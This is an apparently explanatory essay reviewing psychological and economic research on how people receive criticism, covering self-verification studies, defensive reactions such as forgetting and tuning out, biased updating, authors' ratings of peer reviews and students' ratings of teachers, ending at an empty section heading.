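Kwang and Swann did a meta-analysis of studies that measured people's self-views and gave or offered them favourable and unfavourable evaluations. For each outcome, they calculated two correlations. The self-enhancement correlation shows how strongly people in general favoured praise over criticism, and the self-verification correlation shows how much that preference depended on their self-view. People with a poor opinion of themselves can show a self-verification effect while still preferring praise, as long as they favour it less than other people do, so both effects can appear in the same study.

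The table gives the averages after Kwang and Swann removed studies they thought unsuitable. The numbers of studies for single measures come from counting the entries in their tables.

| Outcome | Studies | Self-enhancement | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judgements about the feedback | 38 | .18 | .30 |
| Accuracy of the feedback | 15 | .31 | .33 |
| All feelings about the feedback | 25 | .29 | .13 |
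| Satisfaction with the feedback | 2 | .62 | .03 |
| Liking for the evaluator | 6 | .34 | .35 |
| All feedback seeking | 19 | .22 | .25 |
| Choosing which feedback to see | 6 | .18 | .32 |
| Rating how much one wants each kind | 8 | .41 | .27 |
| Relationship quality, rejection likely | 10 | .31 | .08 |
| Relationship quality, rejection unlikely | 5 | .05 | .19 |

The usual summary of these results is that feelings favour self-enhancement and thoughts favour self-verification (Seih, 2013). The claim about feelings is well supported, but the claim about thoughts is less secure for criticism of work. The most important judgement there is whether the critique is accurate, and the two motives have nearly equal effects on it. Self-verification has the stronger effect on judgements overall largely because of studies that asked whether people attributed their successes and failures to themselves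 or to circumstances.

Kwang and Swann's averages put self-verification slightly ahead of self-enhancement on perceived accuracy, but they also report a test that puts self-enhancement ahead. The contradiction probably arises because the test included four studies that they had left out of the averages, since its sample size matches the full set of 19 accuracy studies. Across all 19, the averages were .27 for self-enhancement and .20 for self-verification, so which motive comes out ahead depends on which studies are included.

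Each removal had a stated reason. Anseel and Lievens (2006), for example, had asked people how useful the feedback was for improving, not how accurate it was. But usefulness is well worth asking about when people have requested criticism. In that study, people found favourable feedback somewhat more useful (.16), and this hardly depended on their self-view (−.08).

Another accuracy figure looks doubtful. Kwang and Swann list the 1987 crossfire experiment at .30 for self-enhancement and .28 for self-verification, but the statistics in the 1987 paper imply about .41 and .67. Their figure for mood matches the paper. Correcting the accuracy figures for this experiment would move the accuracy average a little towards self-verification.

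A more general problem is that the significance tests treat the evidence as thousands of separate participants, although the averages being compared come from a few dozen studies that differ a good deal from one another. When each study is counted once, self-enhancement still clearly has the stronger effect on feelings, but the differences on accuracy and feedback seeking become small enough to be due to chance.

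Studies of relationships suggest that the source of criticism matters. Kwang and Swann divided these studies by whether a negative opinion could mean the partner might leave. In dating couples, where that was a risk, people were happier when their partners thought highly of them, whatever they thought of themselves. Married people had less reason to fear rejection, and they felt closer to spouses who agreed with them about their specific strengths and weaknesses.

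Rudich and Vallacher (1999) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 50 people. When the critical evaluator seemed likely to reject them, participants favoured praise so strongly that the self-verification effect reversed, to −.62. Kwang and Swann left this experiment out of their averages because it mixed criticism with rejection. Real critics often mix the two as well. A literary agent who points out faults is usually also declining the book, so the novelist might find the same criticisms easier to accept from an editor she has hired. None of these researchers tested this with writers.

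### What this implies for ratings

If the novelist thinks her chapter is brilliant and gives the critique a low rating, she probably found it both unpleasant and wrong. In the crossfire experiment, confident students rated the accuracy of criticism at 10.50 on a scale that started at 5.

If she has private doubts about the chapter, feeling bad would lower her rating of the critic, while finding the criticism accurate would raise it. The crossfire experiment's closest measure to a star rating was how much students liked the evaluator, which the statistical analysis showed depended on both thoughts and feelings. Criticism lowered liking by 5.9 points among confident students and by 2.9 among unconfident ones. On this evidence, a writer with doubts would still mark an accurate critic down, but only about half as much as a confident writer would.

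Critics risk less by giving praise. Unconfident students doubted the favourable evaluation, rating its accuracy at only 20.62, but they liked the person who wrote it just as much as confident students did. A novelist might therefore give five stars to a flattering review she doesn't believe.

If people who ask for criticism of their writing are as confident as those who seek feedback at work, many of them are likely to find the criticism unpleasant and disagree with it. But a generally confident person can be realistic about a particular draft, and asking for criticism may be a sign of doubt.

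A quick star rating may reflect how criticism feels more than whether it seems true. None of these studies collected star ratings, so this is an inference, but several results support it. Mood differed most between praised and criticised students when they reported it straight away, and people whose attention was limited preferred favourable evaluators. Satisfaction, the measure closest to what rating forms measure, followed self-enhancement almost entirely, with correlations of .62 and .03. Only two studies measured satisfaction, with 555 people in total, but their results were similar.

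The inference is also open to doubt because people usually rate a critique just after reading it, and reading a detailed critique of one's own chapter takes more thought than choosing a partner while distracted. A writer who is told that the two sisters in her chapter sound alike may well check a page of dialogue before she gives the critique a star rating.

An experiment could settle this. Researchers would first ask writers privately how good they thought their chapter was. They would then randomly give each writer either a critical or an admiring review, using reviews that independent editors had judged equally careful. Some writers would rate their review immediately, while others would mark each comment as right or wrong before rating it.

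If immediate star ratings mainly record feelings, criticism should lower a reviewer's rating about as much among writers who doubted their chapter as among writers who loved it. If they mainly record judgements, criticism should lower the doubters' ratings far less, and the doubters might even rate the critical review higher. If the inference is right, immediate ratings will fit the first pattern, and ratings made after the point-by-point check will be closer to the second. If both sets of ratings showed the same pattern, the inference would be wrong, and asking people to slow down before rating wouldn't help.

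### Reasons for caution

Many of the studies were small. The crossfire experiment had between 18 and 33 students in each of its four groups, and two of the studies of feedback seeking that Kwang and Swann included had 21 and 10 participants. They found only one suitable study of whether people argue with feedback that doesn't fit, and it had 24 participants. Studies this size give unreliable estimates, and researchers are more likely to publish the ones that happen to show large effects.

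Swann also has a stake in the result. He originated self-verification theory, ran several of the studies in the meta-analysis, and helped decide which others to exclude. But he and Kwang published the averages with and without the exclusions, so readers can see how much the exclusions matter.

Truly negative self-views also seem uncommon. The "unconfident" students in the crossfire experiment came from the bottom fifth, yet averaged 46 on a questionnaire whose midpoint was 48, so they were closer to lukewarm about themselves than to self-critical. The experiment shows how people of middling confidence react to mildly bad news, but it is weaker evidence about people who really dislike themselves. If most people have good opinions of themselves, the crossfire may affect only a minority. Doubts about a single piece of work are probably more common than doubts about one's whole personality, but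 these studies did not measure how common they are.

The claim about feelings also depends largely on people's reports of their own moods. Ayduk argues in *Consistency over flattery* that it may therefore be premature, and looks at blood pressure and creative performance as well. The paper presents these responses as evidence of self-verification. If that is right, praise that doesn't fit a person's self-view may cause some strain even when the person reports feeling good.

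Replication results are mixed. Many studies by different research groups have found the broad pattern for feelings. On accuracy, the self-verification effect was larger than the self-enhancement effect in only eight of the 15 studies that Kwang and Swann kept. Social psychologists have also become more wary of famous findings from this period. *Social Psychology's Empty-Self Metaphor and the Replication Crisis* links research programmes such as social priming, which concerns how subtle cues influence behaviour, to the assumption that the self is passive. That criticism doesn't apply to self-verification research, which assumes a strong and stable self, but small experiments can be misleading whatever theory they test.

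The biggest difference between the crossfire students and the novelist is that the students were evaluated on their personality, while she wants feedback on her work. The students were told how they supposedly came across while reading aloud behind soundproof glass. They had not asked for the evaluation and couldn't do much about it, whereas the novelist asked about a chapter she can rewrite. *SeER Model of Constructive Feedback* proposes that constructive feedback threatens the self-image of both giver and recipient, and describes this threat as understudied.

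A 1984 study by Moreland and Sweeney, one of the closest to real work, found a different pattern in students' reactions to their midterm exam marks. Students with low self-esteem generally thought good marks described them better than bad ones, so they favoured good marks in their judgements as well as their feelings. Swann and colleagues replied that most college students have fairly high self-esteem, so by splitting their sample at the middle, Moreland and Sweeney had probably put many confident students in the low group. That objection is reasonable, and Kwang and Swann later excluded the study's accuracy result from their review for another reason, because it had been adjusted for how well the students expected to do. But an exam mark is much closer to a critique of a chapter than a stranger's impression through a one-way mirror is. If the exam result is the better guide, even a writer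 with doubts about her chapter may persuade herself that the critic is wrong.

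## How people defend themselves against criticism

A writer can keep criticism from changing anything by persuading herself that the critic is wrong. She can also decide that he is a snob, skim the rest of his letter, forget its most serious point within days, or send her next chapter to her sister instead. Any of these responses may be defensive, but any may also have an innocent explanation, such as the critic actually being a snob.

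In *Consequences of individual feedback on behavior in organizations*, Ilgen, Fisher and Taylor described how people perceive feedback, accept it, and then form an intention to act on it. Defences interrupt this process at different stages. People who tune out criticism don't fully perceive it, while those who dispute its accuracy or discount the critic don't accept it. A writer may also accept a point but forget it before she revises. If she turns to kinder critics, the next piece of criticism never reaches her.

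Accepting criticism doesn't guarantee that people will change. *Task based performance feedback and subsequent worker performance* found that the content of the message mattered most for later performance. People's perceptions of the message also mattered because they influenced whether people accepted it. When participants spelled out what they planned to do, a measure of their goals explained a further 5% of the variation in performance.

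### Disputing the accuracy

Much of the workplace evidence comes from 360-degree feedback, in which a manager's boss, peers and subordinates all rate her, and she usually rates herself too. Joan Brett and Leanne Atwater studied managers' reactions to such ratings in a 2001 paper in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*. Managers with lower ratings thought them less accurate and reacted more negatively. Those who reacted badly or doubted the accuracy also found the feedback less useful. A facilitator who worked with the managers then judged the ones who found it less useful to be less focused on developing their skills. This is roughly what the model predicts when someone stops at acceptance.

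*Reactions of leaders to 360-degree feedback from subordinates and peers*, a survey of managers at a large public utility, found a similar result. Managers with higher overall ratings were more accepting of what their peers and subordinates said, but in this survey ratings were less consistently linked to how useful managers found the feedback. Only 49 of the 220 managers surveyed gave valid data in all three waves. If the managers who were angriest about their ratings were less likely to finish, the survey understates how much low ratings reduce acceptance of feedback.

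Colleagues' ratings are opinions, so neither study can show whether a manager who disputed a low rating was protecting herself or was right. Researchers can tell the difference only if they know how accurate the feedback is.

### Does bad news count for less?

Economists have given people feedback of known reliability and compared their resulting beliefs with those implied by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that she scored in the top half on a test, and then gets a message that is right three times out of four. Under Bayes' rule, her odds are multiplied by three if the message is good and divided by three if it is bad, so good news should take her to 75% and bad news to 25%. If she gets one good message and one bad one, she should be back at 50%.

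People can depart from this rule by moving too little in both directions, which economists call conservatism, or by moving further for good news than for bad, which they call asymmetric updating. Markus Möbius and colleagues measured both in *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022). The method amounts to estimating a separate weight for each kind of news:

log odds after = δ × log odds before + β₁ × log 3 (if the news is good) − β₂ × log 3 (if the news is bad)

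Someone who follows Bayes' rule has δ, β₁ and β₂ all equal to 1. Conservatism means β₁ and β₂ are below 1, and asymmetry means β₁ is larger than β₂. If the student's weights were 0.8 for good news and 0.5 for bad (invented figures), a good message would take her from 50% to 71%, and a bad one would take her from 50% to only 37%. After one of each she would be at 58%, more confident than before she got any feedback.

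Möbius and colleagues gave participants a test of mental ability, then sent them a series of unreliable messages about whether they had done better than others. On average, participants changed their beliefs less than the evidence justified, and they responded more to good news than to bad. David Eil and Justin Rao had reported something similar in *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), in which people learned how they compared with others in intelligence and physical attractiveness. People followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news. After bad news, their beliefs were more erratic and depended less on the strength of the evidence. When the question had nothing to do with them, the direction of the news made no difference.

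Other experiments haven't found a self-protective bias in how people use feedback. In *Good News and Bad News Are Still News* (2019), Alexander Coutts compared news about participants' own performance, news that affected only their earnings, and news about neutral matters. People departed from Bayes' rule similarly in all three cases, which suggests that the errors come from how people handle probabilities rather than a wish to protect themselves. Zachary Grossman and David Owens (2012) found that people who received unreliable feedback about a quiz thought it had understated their scores. They traced this to people's inflated opinions of themselves before the feedback and found no bias in how people used it.

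Asymmetric updating is therefore plausible but unsettled, and may depend on the task and on how researchers calculate the benchmark. Grossman and Owens's explanation matters most for criticism. A writer who overrates her chapter will resist an accurate critique even if she weighs the evidence perfectly, because her initial opinion was so far from the truth.

### Disliking the critic

People can also accept what a critic says and still take it out on the critic. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments that tested whether people do this even to someone who delivers bad news they could not have influenced.

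*"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several experiments on how people react to those who deliver bad news. In the first, a research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2, then handed it to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost found the colleague less likeable than winners did. In another, participants imagined a hospital visit in which one nurse reported the result of a skin biopsy and another scheduled the follow-up appointment. They liked the first nurse less when the biopsy showed cancer, but the result did not affect how much they liked the second nurse.

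John and colleagues argue that when chance goes against people, they look for a reason and blame the nearest person. Participants disliked the person who brought bad news more when the news was unexpected. In another experiment, participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the main headline in the next day's *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong tended to think that the researcher who told them so had wanted them to lose. Participants disliked messengers less when the researchers made it clear that the messenger meant well.

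Unlike a messenger, a critic makes the judgement himself, so the recipient can reasonably hold him responsible for it. But the experiments show that people can dislike someone for bad news that was nobody's fault, so dislike of a critic is poor evidence that he did anything wrong. The experiments don't show that recipients ignore critics they dislike. They mainly measured how much people liked the messenger, although Warren notes that in one experiment people also thought the messenger less competent. Seeming less competent would do a critic more damage than being disliked, because the source's credibility mattered at every stage in the study of bank employees.

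The news in all of these experiments concerned luck, health or travel. None of the participants had asked anyone to judge their work, and many only imagined the situation.

### Tuning out

People can stop paying attention to criticism without forming any opinion of the critic. In *Not Learning From Failure*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019) tested this in five studies with 1,674 participants. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, mostly by guessing, and then heard whether they were right. Either result revealed the correct answer. The researchers then tested what participants had learned.

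According to Chicago Booth's account of the work, telemarketers who were told they were right got 62% of the later questions about customer service correct, while those told they were wrong got 48%, about what they would have scored by guessing. In a similar task, online workers guessed the meanings of invented symbols, and the scores were 80% for those told they were right and 59% for those told they were wrong. Participants also had lower self-esteem after failing and remembered fewer of their own answers. They learned as much from watching somebody else fail as from watching somebody else succeed. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach concluded that people stop paying attention when they fail because failure threatens their opinion of themselves.

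The *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* offers a different explanation for the symbol task results. Suppose a participant guesses that the left-hand symbol means an animal. The test later asks which symbol means a non-living object. If she has learned nothing from the feedback, she may stick with her guess and choose the right-hand symbol, which is correct only if her guess was right. If 40% of each group learn from the feedback and two thirds of the rest stick with their guess, the success group will score 80% and the failure group 60%. That is almost exactly the reported gap, although both groups learned the same amount. The commentary's own experiment reproduced the effect without giving participants any feedback.

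This explanation also fits the result about other people's failures, since an observer has no guess of her own to stick to. It doesn't so easily explain why people remember fewer of their own answers after failing. The *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure”* accepts that consistency can produce the pattern in some tasks but denies that it does so in the original one, where people would have to believe that they should stick with their first intuition after learning it was wrong. Fishbach has since given consistency a larger role. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* (Fishbach, 2026) names two obstacles that operate together in this task: the tendency to stay with one's first intuition and the tendency to tune out information that threatens one's self-image.

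The gap is easy to reproduce, whatever causes it. In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) found it in two preregistered experiments with 260 participants each. But they also found that small changes to the task could shrink it. The table shows the success groups' advantage over the failure groups in standard deviations.

| Version of the task | Advantage of success over failure | Statistically significant? |
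|---|---|---|
| Earn $0.50 for each correct answer | 1.23 | Yes |
| Lose $0.50 for each wrong answer | 0.26 | No |
| Told only "correct" or "incorrect" | 0.71 | Yes |
| Also shown the correct answer | 0.31 | No |

In the first pair, the payments were identical and only the wording differed, yet people who stood to "lose" money learned from their failures. The evidence on showing the correct answer is weaker than Keith and colleagues' summary suggests. An effect of 0.31 could be real in a sample this size, and the test of whether showing the correct answer changed the gap was not significant (p = .084).

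*Learning from failure* (2024) reports six further preregistered experiments with 1,306 participants. The gap appeared again whether the feedback referred to "your answer" or "the answer", and whether participants expected the task to be easy or hard. It disappeared when participants had to learn a rule and received brief instruction in it after the feedback. In some conditions, people who had failed went on to learn new material better than people who had succeeded.

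These results suggest that detailed critiques may help. The novelist learns as little from "wrong" as from a one-star review, whereas "the sisters speak in the same voice, so try giving the younger one shorter sentences" is closer to the feedback in the versions where people kept learning. She may still stop paying attention partway through a long critique. Fishbach explains that failure can make people anxious and shift their aim from learning to feeling better.

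### Forgetting

The psychologists Constantine Sedikides and Jeffrey Green have studied what people remember of criticism. In their standard procedure, participants read 32 descriptions of behaviour, some flattering and some not. Half the participants imagine that the descriptions refer to them, and the other half that they refer to a stranger called Chris. Later they write down as many as they can remember. People remember flattering and unflattering behaviour equally well when it concerns Chris, but they remember less of the unflattering behaviour when it concerns them. Sedikides and Green call this mnemic neglect.

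People recall unflattering descriptions of themselves less readily than flattering ones, mainly when the descriptions concern traits they consider central to who they are, such as trustworthiness. The difference is much smaller for less important traits, such as modesty, and disappears for traits that people think they can change. People recognise both kinds of description equally well when they see them again, which suggests that they remember the unflattering ones but have more trouble bringing them to mind.

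A rival explanation, self-verification, is that most people think well of themselves and may forget unflattering descriptions because they don't fit that view. In 2004, Green and Sedikides tested this with people who thought poorly of themselves on particular traits, and even these people remembered flattering descriptions better. In another experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand that Chris was exceptionally kind and trustworthy, so that unflattering descriptions of him would also be surprising. Participants still favoured flattering descriptions more when the descriptions were about themselves than when they were about Chris.

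Green and colleagues later found that the effect went away when they first prompted participants to think about improving themselves, or when the feedback came from someone close to the participant instead of a stranger. Both conditions are likely when someone asks a friend to criticise her work, and a chapter is easier to change than a personality. Mnemic neglect may therefore be a small problem for "your opening is slow" and a larger one for "you have no ear for dialogue", which a writer may take as a judgement of a fixed and central ability.

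Most of this research uses imagined feedback and tests memory within a single session. Florian Zimmermann's *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (2020) instead followed people who had received real feedback on a test of mental ability. Bad news lowered their opinion of their performance at first, but a month later much of that effect had faded, whereas the effect of good news had lasted. Participants were also worse at recalling the bad news. An experimenter who measured beliefs only on the day of the feedback would have concluded that people had accepted the bad news.

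### Turning to kinder critics

People who have had enough criticism can avoid hearing more. Fishbach cites research showing that investors check their finances more often when the stock market is rising than when it is falling. In Eil and Rao's experiment, people who had received bad news about their intelligence or looks wanted to avoid learning more.

Paul Green, Francesca Gino and Bradley Staats reported in *Shopping for Confirmation* (2017) that employees tended to drop working relationships with colleagues who had rated them lower than they rated themselves. Employees who couldn't drop such a relationship tended to look for new ones elsewhere. The finding is often repeated, but it needs caution. The paper circulated as a Harvard Business School working paper, which journal referees do not vet. Other papers by Gino have been retracted, though that doesn't show that anything is wrong with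 these data. The main evidence is one company's internal records, which outsiders can't easily check. Until somebody repeats the study elsewhere, it is best to treat the result as a reasonable hypothesis.

Recipients can also end up with kinder critics without choosing new ones, because the people around them may learn that honesty isn't worth the trouble. In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant studied leaders and their teams' psychological safety, the sense that people can speak up without being punished for it. Chief executives who asked for feedback had top teams that board members rated as psychologically safer. So did those who openly discussed criticism they had already received, and each habit predicted safety independently of the other.

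Chief executives with safe teams may find both habits easier, so Coutifaris and Grant also ran a field experiment. According to Psych Safety's *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, they randomly assigned leaders either to ask for criticism or to share criticism they had received. A year later, teams whose leaders had shared criticism felt safer, but teams whose leaders had asked for it did not. Interviews suggested that asking created some openness at first, which faded when leaders became defensive or did nothing with what they heard. They also suggested that leaders who shared criticism had publicly committed themselves to continue, and that their teams began to reciprocate.

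In Big Think's *Share Your Flaws to Spike Psychological Safety*, Grant says employees keep quiet partly because they can't tell whether a leader who asks for criticism means it. The experiment measured how safe teams felt, not how honest their criticism was. It also involved people with power over their critics, which a novelist usually lacks. But her friends will also notice if she argues with every comment, and next time they may say only that they enjoyed her writing.

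### When discounting a critic is reasonable

Some apparent defensiveness is good judgement, because the recipient often knows things the critic doesn't. Two sisters in a novel may speak alike in chapter one because chapter nine reveals that one has spent years imitating the other, and a critic who has read only the first chapter can't know this. But the novelist can't tell from her intentions how the chapter affects a reader, and if the critic says he was bored by page four, he knows that better than she does.

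Bayes' rule shows how far a confident person may reasonably resist criticism. Suppose a writer has good grounds to be 90% sure that her opening works, and a critic who is right three times in four says it doesn't. Her odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1, so she should still be 75% sure and can reasonably disagree with him. If a second, equally reliable critic independently agrees with the first, she should be 50% sure, and a third should lower that to 25%. Three friends who discussed the chapter before writing to her don't count as three independent critics. The calculation also doesn't justify her resistance if her initial confidence came from vanity.

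Recipients also have reason to consider who is criticizing them. In a study of 390 managers at a home improvement company, managers reacted better to ratings from people they thought were credible and well placed to observe their work. This is sensible if they were right about who had seen them working, but it is self-serving if they decided that after reading the scores. *Honest feedback* places the barriers to learning in the message, the giver and the recipient, and holds both giver and recipient responsible for removing them.

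A recipient can test whether she is dismissing criticism fairly by asking if she would have discounted the same critic's praise. For example, a writer who would have quoted a reader's praise in her letter to agents can't reasonably dismiss his criticism by saying he doesn't understand literary fiction, because that would discredit his praise too.

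## How people rate those who criticised them

Peer review is a good place to check whether people hold criticism to a stricter standard than praise. Researchers who submit a paper for publication know that other researchers will criticise it. Several reviewers judge the same paper, often reaching different verdicts, and people with no stake in the paper can read and rate the same reviews.

### Authors rating their reviewers

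For *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg and colleagues collected ratings of reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2022. Their 7,740 volunteers were 3,429 submitting authors, 2,395 people who had reviewed the same papers, 493 meta-reviewers, and 1,423 outsiders who knew the field but hadn't handled the papers. They made 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews, scoring each review's overall quality on a seven-point scale. The submitting authors had read their reviews but didn't yet know whether the conference would accept their papers.

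Authors tended to give higher scores to reviews that were more favourable to their paper. The other three groups showed no strong trend like this. If the unfavourable reviews had been worse, the other groups should have given them lower scores too.

Goldberg and colleagues then looked for pairs of similar reviews in which one recommended acceptance and the other rejection. Both reviews had to be of the same paper and rated by the same author, so a harsh author or a weak paper couldn't create a gap between the two ratings. The longer review could be at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter. At least two non-authors also had to have rated each review, and their average scores for the two reviews had to be within a point of each other. Only 418 pairs met all these conditions, so the main result rests on far fewer ratings than the study's 24,638.

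Authors scored the review recommending rejection 1.41 points lower on average. Goldberg and colleagues also calculated how often the favourable review got the higher score, counting a tie as half:

probability = (pairs where the favourable review scored higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The probability that the favourable review in a pair scored higher, counting ties as half, was 0.82. It would be 0.5 if the verdict made no difference and 1 if the favourable review always scored higher. For example, if the favourable review scored higher in 75 of 100 pairs, tied in 14 and scored lower in 11, the probability would be (75 + 7) ÷ 100 = 0.82. This doesn't mean that 82% of authors were biased, since the favourable review would have scored higher about half the time even if the verdict made no difference.

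The matching was imperfect, since two reviews could count as equally good even if outsiders had scored one almost a point higher, so part of the 1.41 may reflect real differences in quality. Authors also know their papers better than anyone and can spot a misreading that an outsider would miss. Some have reason to complain about their reviewers. NeurIPS twice sent a tenth of its papers to two independent groups of reviewers, and according to *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, the decision on 16–23% of papers depended on which group reviewed them. In a 2021 experiment that Goldberg and colleagues cite, people who had written several papers together disagreed about the papers' relative merits 32% of the time, almost as often as authors disagreed with the review process (34%).

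But misreadings can also favour the author. A reviewer who overlooks a fatal flaw has misunderstood the paper as badly as one who imagines a flaw, yet authors gave reviewers who recommended acceptance much higher marks for understanding. The ratings affected neither the reviewers nor the decisions, so authors had nothing to gain from favourable ratings. They were most likely rating the verdict as well as the review, which is outcome bias, though the exact size of this effect can't be determined from the study.

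### Length, disagreement and leniency

Making reviews longer also raised their ratings. Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755 by repeating headings, copying the summary into other sections and pasting in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 people who hadn't already seen the original reviews to rate either a padded or an original one. The padded reviews averaged 4.29 out of 7, compared with 3.73 for the originals.

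The table compares the effect of padding with that of a favourable verdict in the matched pairs. Evaluators scored overall quality on a seven-point scale and the four specific qualities on five-point scales.

| Quality rated | Extra points from authors for a favourable verdict | Extra points from outsiders for padding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Understanding of the paper | 1.12 | 0.25 |
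| Coverage of what a review should discuss | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Support for its claims | 1.28 | 0.31 |
| Constructiveness | 1.15 | 0.37 |

Padding had its largest effect on coverage, although the extra text covered nothing new. The favourable verdict raised the other three specific scores at least three times as much as padding did. This comparison is rough, because different people rated different reviews. But the padding result suggests that a critic who sends the novelist a short letter about her two worst faults could get a lower rating than one who summarises her chapter before making the same two points. Goldberg and colleagues warn that length and favourable verdicts could also distort studies in which authors compare reviews by language models with reviews by people.

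People without a stake also disagreed about which reviews were good. When two evaluators had rated the same two reviews, they ranked them in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, leaving out ties. Random scoring would have produced opposite orders half the time. Outsiders' ratings are therefore useful for checking an author's rating, but a single outsider could easily be wrong.

Some people also give higher scores than others to everything. Goldberg and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the quality of the review, the leniency of the evaluator, and everything else. Leniency varied much more among authors than among the other groups. Based on their estimates, the quality of the review accounted for about 31% of the variation in authors' scores and about 34% in outsiders' scores. A single two-star rating would therefore be weak evidence about the quality of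 a critique, even if the person giving it had no feelings about the verdict.

### Earlier evidence from authors

In 2002, Ellen Weber and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* that authors' satisfaction with peer review depended on whether the journal had accepted their paper. They found no significant link between satisfaction and the quality of the review.

In *Author perception of peer review*, Gibson, Spong and colleagues (2008) invited 445 authors who had submitted papers to a specialist medical journal to take a survey. Among those who replied, 98% of authors whose papers were accepted were satisfied, compared with 80% of those whose papers were rejected. Authors' ratings of individual reviewers did not correlate with the senior editors' ratings. This may reflect different needs rather than bias, since editors want help deciding what to publish, while authors may care more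 about how to improve a paper.

The website SciRev lets researchers rate their experience of submitting a paper to a journal, and those whose papers are rejected give much lower ratings. *Duration and quality of the peer review process* (Huisman and Smits, 2017) analysed 3,500 of these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 4.0 for accepted papers and 2.2 for rejected ones. The difference was 2.03 after adjusting for the length of the first round, the number of rounds and reviewers' reports, the journal's standing, the field, and whether the researcher worked in an English-speaking country.

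The gap may be larger on SciRev because people choose to post there, and authors who feel badly treated have a reason to warn others. The ratings also cover the whole process, so a rejected author can give a journal a low rating because of a long wait, even with no objection to the reviews. Of 961 negative comments, 45% concerned editors and their offices, 39% delays and 15% poor reviews.

Rejected authors rated the review process higher when they had received more reviewers' reports, and this link was weaker among accepted authors. Huisman and Smits suggest that several reports reassure rejected authors that the journal took their paper seriously. More reports usually mean more criticism, so some authors may welcome a long list of faults as a sign of effort even when they resent the decision.

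Astronomy teams that apply to use ALMA, a large telescope in Chile, now review one another's proposals. In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) report that applicants initially found 71% of the comments they received at least somewhat helpful, and put 22% in the top category. They considered most of the rest unhelpful or inaccurate, and called 2% unprofessional. Applicants gave better ratings to comments from reviewers who had ranked their proposal highly. Carpenter and Corvillón suspect that this was partly because the survey showed each comment next to the rank its reviewer had given the proposal.

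In 2025 the observatory asked reviewers instead of applicants to rate the comments, and hid the ranks from them. The 228 reviewers judged 54% of the comments to be high quality, 36% adequate and 10% low quality. The categories had changed, so these figures can't show how much bias the new survey removed. Hiding the ranks from applicants probably wouldn't have been enough, because an applicant can usually tell from a comment whether the reviewer liked the proposal. It is better to ask people with no stake in the proposal, although they may not know which comments helped the applicant.

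### Students rating teachers

Peer review studies can compare authors' ratings with other people's opinions, but they rarely show who was right. Education researchers, however, can check whether the students of highly rated teachers learned more. Their work also matters in practice. *A Large-Scale Observational Study on Obtaining Lightweight, Randomized Weekly Student Feedback* (2026) describes student evaluations as the most common scalable way for universities to monitor how good students think the teaching is.

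Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors for its compulsory courses, so keen students can't all choose the same one. Everyone taking introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams, and the professors share the marking, so a lenient professor can't raise her own students' marks. Even humanities majors must then take courses that build on calculus, such as aeronautics. The researchers could therefore measure how each calculus professor affected results in calculus and in the later courses.

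Professors whose students did well in calculus tended to get higher ratings (rank correlation 0.36), but those whose students did well in later courses tended to get lower ratings (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in the ratings. Students' ratings of how much they had learned followed the same pattern, although their negative link with later results was only marginally significant.

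These students could tell which professors had helped them do well in the current exam, but not which had prepared them for later courses. Carrell and West suggest that some professors teach closely to the exam while others give a deeper understanding that is useful later. They also consider that students who get disappointing calculus marks may work harder afterwards to make up for them. In that case, low ratings would go with later success partly because the professor had taught badly.

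The negative correlation comes only from calculus professors, so the result is also less general than people sometimes suggest. A 2008 version of the paper, which covered more subjects, concluded only that ratings predicted later results poorly. Professors' effects were small as well. A calculus professor who was one standard deviation better raised students' results by about 5% of a standard deviation.

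Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Italy, which also assigned students to teachers at random. Teachers whose students did better in later courses tended to get lower ratings. Braga and colleagues suggest this is because students rate teachers by how pleasant the course was. In support, they found that the weather affected ratings, though it has little to do with how well someone teaches.

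A negative link between ratings and learning may not be typical. A 2017 meta-analysis by Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez pooled studies of courses in which different teachers taught parallel classes, and found no significant relationship between a teacher's ratings and how much students learned. They argued that earlier reviews had found a positive relationship because those reviews relied heavily on small studies, which tend to be published when their results are striking. The safest conclusion across many courses is that ratings reveal little about learning. The claim that students punish good teachers rests on a few careful studies in particular places.

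In a 2019 study, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues taught introductory physics students at Harvard the same material either through a polished lecture or through active learning, in which students worked on problems together before the instructor explained the answers. Students learned more from the active classes but felt they had learned less. The researchers concluded that students took the extra mental effort as a sign that they were learning badly, when it was helping.

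A writer could misjudge a critique in the same way if it makes her work harder. The novelist might prefer an editor who corrects her commas to one who asks what the younger sister wants, because she can accept forty corrections in an afternoon and feel that the chapter is much better. Answering the question about the sister might take her a week and leave her feeling worse about the book, even if it teaches her something she uses in every later chapter.

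### What carries over to requested criticism

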